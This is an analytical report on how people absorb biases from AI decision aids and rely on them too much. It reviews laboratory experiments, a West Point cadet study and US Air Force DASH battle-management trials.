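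The more important measure is the first answer, which people gave before they saw the network's. The share of these answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.72 per cent in the first of six blocks to 61.44 per cent in the last. By then the group had moved about three-quarters of the way from its own baseline to the network's 65 per cent. Participants received no information about which answers were right.

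Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop with a snowball effect, but they never retrained the network on the last group's answers. They measured each step once, so what would happen in a second round is an inference.

### Human partners and false labels

To test whether people would pass on the bias in the same way, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with human participants. These participants saw the first group's answers to 100 arrays and then judged ten new ones. They answered "more sad" for 54.8 per cent, which was not reliably different from the first group. When another group worked with these human partners, its initial answers did not become more biased.

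However, the human partners were much less biased than the network, so participants had less bias to pick up. People may also treat advice differently when they believe it comes from a machine. Glickman and Sharot separated the two explanations by misleading some participants about whether their partner was a human or a machine.

| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block | Switched after a disagreement |
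| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| Network | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | Person | No trend (average 51.5%) | No trend | 11.3% |

Participants who saw human answers switched almost three times as often when the answers were labelled as coming from an AI. The slower change in people's own judgement depended on both the label and the content of the answers, and it was largest when a biased network was correctly labelled as an AI.

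Deferring to the network was reasonable, since it was right on 66 per cent of arrays, slightly more than the people who supplied its training data. But its errors were much more skewed in one direction. A decision aid can therefore be more accurate than its users and still make them more biased, and a staff that compares only the two accuracy rates will miss the added bias.

### What people noticed

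In a second experiment, 120 people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage were going from left to right. They worked in turn with three simple algorithms. One was always right, one gave answers averaging 25 percentage points too high, and one made errors about as large as the biased algorithm's but scattered in both directions. Participants had to give their own estimate and decide how much weight to give the algorithm's answer before seeing it, so they could not simply copy it.

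The biased algorithm moved people's own estimates from 0.62 points too high to 2.66. The accurate one reduced their average error from 15.03 points to 13.48. The algorithm with scattered errors had no reliable effect on bias or average error. In follow-up experiments, groups of 50 each used a single algorithm for five blocks, and both effects grew over time. The biased algorithm added about 5 points of bias, and the accurate one removed 3.55 points of error. People learned from the algorithm in both cases, and whether this helped them depended on its accuracy.

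Glickman and Sharot asked participants how much each algorithm had influenced them, and participants rated the accurate one highest. They rated the biased one no higher than the scattered one, although only the biased one had shifted their estimates. Glickman and Sharot also calculate that the biased and accurate algorithms had equally strong effects. This result is less secure because it requires putting a change in bias and a change in error on a common scale, and one of their two methods divides by a starting bias close to zero.

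A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When prompted for photographs of a financial manager, it produced images of White men 85 per cent of the time. Participants picked a White man as the probable financial manager in 32.36 per cent of choices before seeing these images and 38.20 per cent afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

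### Later studies

Research since then supports parts of the loop. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that biased AI advice strengthened gender stereotypes beyond their measured starting level in several samples of English-speaking adults. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that language models were more biased than people when judging competence from faces. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people given a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. These studies test the same idea with other materials, and none repeats the face experiment.

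By contrast, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found evidence that human forecasters had not absorbed the biases of language models. It compared the errors of the forecasters and the models across categories of question. Before ChatGPT was available, the two patterns of error had a correlation of 0.87. If forecasters had then absorbed the models' biases, the correlation should have stayed high or risen, but it fell to −0.28. The kinds of question may also have changed, so the fall does not prove that people resisted the models. The high initial correlation does suggest that the models had inherited errors people were already making. A decision aid that shares its user's errors could do harm simply by agreeing with the user, who then has less reason to reconsider.

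Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides some evidence over a short period. In the experiment, 175 students classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave a wrong recommendation for every sample that was 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light, and a correct one for all the others. After 60 samples, the students continued without the AI.

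| What students were told about the AI | Errors on the misleading samples, with the AI | Errors on the same kind of sample, after the AI was switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |

After the AI was gone, students who had been told nothing about its accuracy still made errors on 19 per cent of the samples where its advice had been wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the mirror-image samples, where its advice had been right. The warning reduced errors while students were using the AI, but the differences between the groups afterwards were not statistically significant. In a later experiment, Vicente and Matute found that students who used the AI made more errors than students who never had its help, even when the AI users had been warned.

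The students who received no information also gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate, 22 per cent when the true rate was 17. They still followed the AI more than the other students did. To reject a particular recommendation, they needed to know which kind of sample the AI got wrong.

### A simple model of the loop

The following model is an illustration and does not come from Glickman and Sharot. Let h be people's bias, starting at 3 percentage points. In each round, developers retrain the aid on people's answers, and the aid ends up with twice their bias, 2h. People then move 20 per cent of the way from their own bias towards the aid's:

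new h = h + 0.2 × (2h − h) = 1.2h

The bias grows by a fifth each round and reaches 3 × 1.2⁵, or about 7.5 points, after five rounds.

Suppose people check some results against an independent source at the end of each round and remove a fraction c of the bias. The growth factor becomes 1.2 × (1 − c), so the bias shrinks only if c is greater than one sixth. In the first round, the bias rises from 3 to 3.6 points, and the check has to remove 0.6 points, one sixth of 3.6, to bring it back to 3. The table compares three cases.

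| Round | Aid retrained every round | Aid stays at 6 points | Aid retrained, and checks remove 20% of the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.4 |

If developers never retrain the aid, people's bias approaches the aid's own bias of 6 points but doesn't exceed it. Retraining removes that limit, so an aid that learns from its users needs outside checks more than one that stays the same.

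The threshold of one sixth depends entirely on the assumed numbers. In the dot experiment, people who worked with only the biased algorithm moved about 20 per cent of the way towards it, as in the model. The effect was much stronger in the face experiment, where the network multiplied the bias by five and people moved three-quarters of the way towards the network. Those figures would make the growth factor 4 and require checks that remove more than three-quarters of the bias each round. At that rate a bias of 3 points would reach 48 in two rounds, close to the task's maximum of 50, so the growth could not continue for long. When the network was trained on clean answers, it did not enlarge the bias at all, and the model would predict no growth.

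The model also assumes that people contribute only their bias. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) allows for the possibility that people improve on the aid. It compares the quality of the decisions people make with an aid to that of the aid's own recommendations. Retraining on these decisions produces a better aid if people improve on the recommendations, and a worse one if they make them worse. People may then improve on the better aid again. The process stops when people's decisions are no better or worse than the aid's recommendations, which can happen well short of the best possible decisions.

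Sühr and colleagues gave 1,408 participants ten puzzles each, in which they had to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited capacity. Models of varying quality suggested solutions, and people improved on many of them. From these results, the researchers estimated that repeated retraining would settle at around 92 per cent of the maximum value, though they did not carry out the retraining. Some participants submitted solutions worse than the suggestion in front of them, although the two were fairly easy to compare, and offering money for good performance made no difference.

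People probably did well here because they could add up the value of a bag. Sühr and colleagues point out that an organisation without access to the true answers cannot tell improvement from decline. If it scores each new model by how well it matches its employees' decisions, the model can score highly whether those decisions are getting better or worse. The same problem would arise in a headquarters that treats approved target nominations as correct. This is one form of the self-confirming loop described earlier.

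### A naval game with two advisers

Even when people do see bad results, they have to work out what caused them. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this in a naval game funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them, who played six games each.

The player commands an aircraft carrier and five aircraft against an enemy carrier group. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommends how many aircraft to use in defence and another recommends how many to send to attack. Each adviser has information only about its own region. The player has 30 seconds to enter a decision. An aircraft can stay active for at most two minutes after launch, so a player who sends everything at once may have nothing left for the next wave. The final score depends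 on the damage done to each carrier, and the game shows negative scores as zero.

Neither adviser was reliable. The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, whereas players scored better by sending them later and a few at a time. The attack adviser favoured early attacks, but timing had a comparatively small effect on the score, so players who wanted to do better after a defeat should usually have changed their defence.

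Parakh and Feigh classified each game by how cautious the player had been, then compared it with the next. After a score of zero, players who had concentrated on attack, or had defended as the defence adviser favoured, changed strategy more often than very cautious players. Players tended to become more cautious after heavy losses but showed no reliable shift after smaller ones. They changed strategy less after a success.

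After a bad game, many players kept the same defence and postponed their attack instead. They overrode the attack adviser on timing, which mattered little, and left unchanged the defence that was losing them the game. Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution. They compare it to the "credit assignment" problem in machine learning, the difficulty of working out which of many earlier actions produced a result that arrives only at the end.

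There is stronger evidence that players changed their behaviour than that they blamed an adviser. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players did next. Players also answered questions about how far they trusted each adviser and when it had been wrong, but Parakh and Feigh did not analyse the answers. Holding back an attack also keeps aircraft in reserve for defence, so a player could reasonably do it without thinking that the attack adviser had failed. The game also showed running scores, so players had some warning of the result before the end.

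Another problem is that Parakh and Feigh judged players partly against sequences of advice from games that the advisers had played without a human. Once a player departed from such a sequence, the situation and the advice changed, so players were not all correcting the same mistakes. The best defence was only the one that had scored highest in these games. The experiment had 26 players, so it is better suited to identifying a possible failure than to estimating how common it is.

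The advisers had learned their policies before the experiment and did not learn during play. Their recommendations changed as aircraft moved, but players could not correct how the advisers produced them. The game therefore tests how advisers and results change people, and leaves out people's influence on the advisers.

Misplaced blame would still matter when commanders and decision aids change each other. A brigade's guns might run out of shells because its targeting aid keeps nominating decoys. If the staff concludes that the supply aid ordered too few shells, they will correct the wrong system, and the next version of the targeting aid will contain the same error.

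### From the laboratory to a command staff

The mechanism in the face experiment probably carries over to a military headquarters better than the numbers do. Participants had very little time, were never told the right answers and worked with a machine that erred mostly in one direction. Officers in a headquarters that is short of time and has no independent damage reports are in a similar position. They might gradually come to read drone film as the classifier does, even before they look at its list.

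Her record of approvals and rejections would then be misleading in a new way, because she might reject fewer nominations each month and sincerely agree with every one she approved. She would still have the time and the standing to refuse, but her judgement would no longer be independent of the aid. To detect this, somebody would have to test her without the aid on cases with known answers, as Vicente and Matute did with their students.

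We cannot assume the effect would be the same size in military command. It varied a great deal between faces and dots, and both tasks were brief and unfamiliar. Glickman and Sharot recruited their participants online for £7.50 to £9 an hour, and Parakh and Feigh's were video game players aged 18 to 39. An experienced intelligence officer's knowledge should make her judgment harder to shift, although these experiments did not test that. She also works with colleagues. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, describes AI in military command as redistributing mental work across a network of people, data and tools, which is very different from one person at one screen. Colleagues might catch an error if they have separate sources, but if they all use the same aid, their judgments could shift in the same direction.

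The effect of delay is also hard to extrapolate. A game lasts seven minutes, but the results of a military operation may take weeks to appear and depend on many more decisions, which should make their cause harder to find. However, a staff can keep records and investigate a failure afterwards, which the players had little opportunity to do.

High stakes may even lead people to trust an aid too little rather than too much. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a detailed replica of a decision aid for military targeting. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of what appears to be the same study, which found strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion. This is a good reason not to assume that officers will accept whatever an aid proposes when lives depend on it. The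 slower effect could still occur, because a person can reject some recommendations and still learn from the rest, and an officer may be less wary in routine work such as sorting images.

Military evidence on repeated use is scarce. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the US Army has experimented with generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, but that the technology's effect on thinking and decisions remains unexplored. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) says there is limited behavioural research on automation bias in military settings, and tests one-off advice on West Point cadets.

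## West Point cadets and algorithmic advice

The United States Military Academy at West Point trains future officers of the US Army. In May 2025, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin asked 236 of its cadets to identify aircraft and offered them advice that was often wrong. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, describes the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but it is much less clear whether their military education was the reason.

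The civilians came from an earlier survey, in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used only the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets volunteered through a compulsory international relations course, in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total.

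### From first answer to final answer

In each round, the participant looks at a picture of an aircraft and decides whether it belongs to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide explains the three features that distinguish the two: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. Participants start with five untimed practice rounds and learn immediately after each whether they were right. Ten test rounds follow, each with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In the five harder test rounds, one of the three features is completely hidden.

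When a cadet answers "friendly", for example, the screen shows a recommendation from a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It also describes the teammate as having had "extensive testing and training" for the task or as still being tested and trained. If the recommendation is "enemy", the cadet sees a reminder of the first answer and can keep it or switch. In about one round in nine, the cadet gets no advice and the first answer stands.

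The survey randomized the type of adviser, its description and whether its advice was correct. The advice was therefore right about half the time, even when the adviser was described as extensively tested. With only two possible answers, such advice contains no information about the aircraft, although it may prompt a second look. Participants were told how well tested the adviser was, but not how often it would be right.

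### Switching and following wrong advice

According to the paper's descriptive tables, cadets changed their first answer in 14 per cent of rounds with advice, and civilians in 23 per cent. These figures combine advice from humans and algorithms, and include both good and bad changes.

The text of the paper also gives switching rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians, without explaining why they are so much lower than the 14 and 23 per cent in its tables. Including the rounds without advice does not account for the difference, because it would reduce the table rates only to about 12 and 20 per cent. The table rates are the safer figures for how often people changed their minds, because the paper defines what they measure.

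Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the recommendation against the guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Final answer differed from first, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
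| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the advice was correct in about half of the rounds counted. The adjusted estimates leave those rounds out and allow for differences in practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. By these estimates, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow the algorithm when it was wrong.

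The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so a rate of 44.4 per cent of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Yet they had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice. In many of these rounds, they had probably given the right answer already, seen the AI agree, and kept it. The paper defines following advice as switching to match it, so it seems to have counted these agreements as rejections.

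If so, the near-identical rates are weak evidence for or against algorithm aversion, and they do not support the paper's conclusion that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of an algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

The same way of counting probably makes the civilians look better than they were. A participant whose first answer was wrong could not be misled by an AI that made the same mistake. Civilians were wrong more often, so they had fewer correct answers to give up. If accuracy in the easier rounds was about the same as during practice, cadets gave up a correct answer roughly one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and civilians one time in three.

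### Did people notice how well tested the adviser was?

A low switching rate does not by itself show good judgement, because someone who never reads the advice never switches and so never follows a wrong recommendation. In this experiment, ignoring the adviser was a good strategy for anyone who could be right more than half the time. It would be a poor strategy with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, because a cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time alone would lose 13 percentage points of accuracy by ignoring it.

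*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with AI. It defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Rates of switching or agreement cannot measure this ability, just as approval rates could not distinguish Major Hale from Major Orr.

The cadets switched more often when the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). These figures belong to the lower set of switching rates, which the paper does not explain, so the difference within each group is more informative than the levels. The cadets also switched at almost the same rate for human advisers (6.1 per cent) as for AI advisers (6.5 per cent).

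This is better evidence of sound reliance than their low switching rate, because the cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as tested. Officers need to adjust their reliance in this way when developers replace one version of an aid with another, or when a classifier tested in summer has to work in snow. Doing so could not improve the cadets' scores here, because the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. The experiment shows that cadets use information about an adviser's testing, but not whether they can recognise a bad recommendation from an adviser with an excellent record.

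### How knowledge of AI affects reliance

Horowitz and Kahn designed the nine-country study to test whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They scored each participant from 0 to 1 on an index that combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They expected to see the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would be more discriminating.

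The results broadly fit this prediction. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores switched after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with more background, then fell to 16 per cent at the top of the index. Some switches were from wrong answers to correct ones, so the rise shows greater reliance on the AI, but not all of it was necessarily over-reliance.

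A little knowledge of AI seems to increase reliance on it, but the evidence that reliance falls with greater knowledge is weaker, because few participants knew a great deal. The model's published coefficients put the peak at an index score of about 0.42, and roughly three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31. The predicted 16 per cent applies to a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score in the sample, 0.86, the model predicts a rate of about 19 or 20 per cent, much the same as for people with no background in AI. The unadjusted averages do peak earlier, near the middle of the sample, and then decline.

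The West Point cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index, compared with 0.25 for the matched civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this to mean that the cadets were further along the curve towards sound reliance. The unadjusted averages support this reading, but on the fitted curve the cadets would be almost exactly at the peak.

Horowitz and Kahn also found some evidence that a background in AI helps people choose when to switch. They looked at the switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of these switches that were improvements rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

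Participants with a perfect practice score switched more often when the AI had been tested extensively (about 20 per cent of the time) than when it had not (16 per cent). Those with low scores switched at about the same rate in both cases. Civilians who were good at identifying aircraft therefore behaved somewhat like the cadets.

### Following a wrong chatbot under time pressure

In the aircraft task, people commit to an answer before they see any advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what happens when people can ask an AI first. They gave 1,372 people questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on ChatGPT. Hidden instructions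 made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When it was wrong, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time. Some would have made the same mistake alone, since the chatbot gave the answer people are inclined to give anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of its influence. People without the chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of questions correctly. Those with access scored 71.0 per cent on the questions it got right and 31.5 per cent on those it got wrong. Access also raised their confidence by about 12 percentage points, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

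Shaw and Nave then gave some participants 30 seconds for each question. The time limit barely changed how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers. They did so 72.3 per cent of the time under the limit and 74.6 per cent without it. Gupta (2026), who applies the experiment to war in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, writes instead that the limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it.

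The tripling comes from an analysis of all three experiments, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88. The analysis compares people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and got the question right, leaving out those who rejected it but gave a different wrong answer. Under time pressure, successful rejections fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2 per cent, and unsuccessful ones rose by about 8 points to 13.8 per cent. Participants could still doubt the chatbot, but fewer had time to work out the right answer. The difference between rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one matters less to an officer who can reject a target nomination and not fire than to an air defence crew that must quickly identify what is approaching.

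A third experiment offered some participants money for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, but still failed to reject more than half of them. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92.2 per cent of the time compared with 87.6. Both changes are improvements in appropriate reliance. Shaw and Nave assigned the participants at random, so the money and feedback very probably caused the improvements, though the experiment cannot separate their effects.

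The much lower rates at West Point do not show that cadets would have resisted this chatbot, because the tasks differed. Shaw and Nave also measured how often people followed advice they had chosen to seek, whereas nearly everyone in the aircraft task received advice after answering. Answering first may protect people's judgement, but neither study varied the order to test this.

### Does military education improve reliance?

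Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin offer a plausible explanation for the cadets' results. All cadets receive military training, and West Point teaches them to work with AI. The cadets were also enthusiastic about AI without thinking it infallible. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

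Paul Lushenko's surveys support the same conclusion. He and Robert Sparrow asked US cadets about future war, and in another survey he used an experiment within the US military to study trust in AI. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's summary of this research, military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. Such surveys measure attitudes, however, and Raees and Papangelis warn that trust is a poor guide to whether people rely on AI appropriately. An officer who favours strict oversight in a questionnaire may still approve a bad recommendation when tired.

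The experiment cannot separate education from the other differences between the groups. West Point selects its students, and the cadets were much better at the task before they received any advice. The civilians' practice score of 52 per cent was barely above chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, so some of what the paper counts as automation bias may have been reasonable. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers allowed for the other differences, which weakens this objection, though a score from only five rounds is a crude measure of skill.

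The statistical analysis counts against the theory that AI education made the difference. Membership of the West Point group predicted whether participants followed wrong advice, but their AI background, as measured by the index, did not. The cadets' military training or ability could explain the difference, or they could have taken the survey more seriously because a course director had sent it.

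Timing is another possible cause. The civilians answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, but they concede that wider use of AI since 2022 explains part of the cadets' higher scores on the AI index. By 2025, many students had probably seen a chatbot make a confident mistake, which could make anyone more careful. Surveying civilian students in the same month as the cadets would have removed this uncertainty.

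A stronger test would train a randomly chosen half of a class before the others and then compare both halves on an aid with known errors. Existing research gives little reason to expect the training to work. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven studies found an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the review is also a weak basis for predictions about experienced officers.

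Cadets also differ greatly from serving commanders. A colonel has more experience, more responsibilities and perhaps less time to look at any one picture. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, other services and officers later in their careers. They also note that their design could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the aid has not alerted them. A staff working from a list of target nominations could easily make such errors.

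The adviser in the experiment did not learn, and participants could not correct it or track its record over ten rounds, so the feedback between people and a trained AI explored in the laboratory studies could not develop. An aid that was right for months might make a cadet less vigilant in a way that an adviser giving random advice could not. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

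They also note that military organisations can create over-reliance through procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The cadets could keep their first answer without having to explain why. An officer who must justify rejections, but not approvals, to a superior might recognise that the same recommendation is wrong and approve it anyway.

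## The US Air Force's DASH planning experiments

In a series of experiments that began in April 2025, the US Air Force gave its air battle managers software that could produce hundreds of recommendations for a single problem, whereas the West Point cadets had received one at a time. An air battle manager watches a radar display, on the ground or in a surveillance aircraft, and directs aircraft and weapons during an operation. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan explains that the work is slow because the battle manager has to find everything a strike needs, which may include a weapon on one aircraft, a different weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link.

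The experiments are called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, programmers from several companies and the Air Force write decision aids in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas, and military crews try them in simulated battles. Each sprint in 2025 covered one small part of command and control. The Air Force picks these parts from its Transformational Model, which divides command and control into 52 decisions. Nearly all the results come from the Air Force's own officials, who mostly describe them as initial.

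### DASH-1 and DASH-2

DASH-1, in April 2025, tested software for a task the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". Given something in the battle, such as an enemy unit or a friendly one short of fuel, the software had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable. American and Canadian crews first ran a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software.

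*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article from an Air Force public affairs office, reports that the average decision took one seventh as long with the software as without it. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate. The crews had to work without the software first because the developers were still writing it, so they had already practised on one scenario when they began using it. A second crew repeating the exercise without software would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

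DASH-2 followed in July with a task called "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. The choices included aircraft, Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. The software gave the battle manager a ranked list, often with reasons.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team in charge of DASH, told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. He said that the software had the same error rate as people, and that a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

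Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the same team, was more reserved at a conference that September. He said the software had produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide a target's heat from the sensor. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

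*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account by Henley, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". That is compatible with General Claude's remark, because people make unworkable plans too. One company's recommendations were 70 per cent valid, so three in ten were unsound. Ohlund said the fix would have raised validity to more than 90 per cent, but that figure does not come from another run.

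If one fix would have removed at least 20 of those 30 percentage points, one flaw probably caused about two-thirds of that tool's unsound recommendations. A battle manager who knows about such a flaw can discard every plan that contains it, but one who doesn't may see the same mistake in several plans and be reassured because they agree.

The published speed gains are hard to reconcile, though they may measure different things. A drop from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain, while Breaking Defense calculates a 400-fold gain in plans per minute and Ohlund reported a 16-fold gain. All three figures cover only how fast the software produced recommendations, not the time a person would need to check them.

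### DASH-3 and the 97 per cent

In September 2025, DASH-3 asked for whole courses of action, with routes, timing, fuel and supporting aircraft. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the results:

| | People | Software |
| --- | --- | --- |
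| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Up to 90% less |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

Ohlund qualified this comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given the crews problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and cyber. One enlisted airman had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare, though SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes Ohlund as saying the group also included senior people. The 48 per cent therefore describes a mixed group working on unfamiliar problems and is a poor guide to how battle managers do at their ordinary work.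 A war against a strong enemy could also bring unfamiliar problems, so the test was not unreasonable.

People and software started from the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's broad guidance and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The people had to read and remember it under stress. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and "translated all the narratives" so that its software could use them. The tool's score therefore reflects the developers' preparation as well as the algorithm, and in a war somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed.

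The 97 per cent is also the best result from six companies' tools, compared with a typical result for people. Neither article gives the other tools' scores. Choosing the highest score raises the figure even when the tools are equally good. If six tools each had an 85 per cent chance of producing a valid plan, and each produced 30 plans, the highest of the six scores would average about 93 per cent by luck alone. An effect of that size would explain only part of the gap of 49 percentage points, but the unfamiliar problems and the prepared data may account for much of the rest.

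DASH-3 was also a weak test of the error that General Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather. Henley explains that people introduced it by hand instead, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could score 97 per cent under these conditions without having learned to keep infrared weapons out of cloud.

Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. The published figures compare people with software, and omit how often crews using the software recognised its bad plans. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who worked on the sprints, predicts in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that people and machines together will outperform either alone. Testing her prediction would require a validity score for the plans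 that crews chose with the software's help.

### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tasks from all three sprints in an experiment called MASH (M for "Multi"). Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes one tool that recommends what could be done about a target, another that ranks the capabilities suited to each action, and a third that adds the supporting forces needed to carry out each match. Different companies supplied the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that it could now finish five or six in that time.

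Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis was continuing but early trends resembled the previous results. Another DASH took place in July 2026 with a crew led by a member of the Space Force. Henley said in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the companies and crews could see measurements of each trial as it ran. None of these accounts reports what share of the plans were valid, so they do not show whether the best DASH-3 result would hold up on new problems.

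### How developers and battle managers changed each other

Before writing any code for DASH-2, the developers watched crews work without machine help. They then tested their code in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to the battle managers, who told them what was wrong. Some developers went through the simulation themselves while airmen instructed them. Mohan told DefenseScoop that this had helped teach the companies "to speak the language" of battle management. During MASH, Frost saw the number and quality of submitted plans rise markedly in the second week. Developers had changed their tools by then, but the crews had also had a week's practice.

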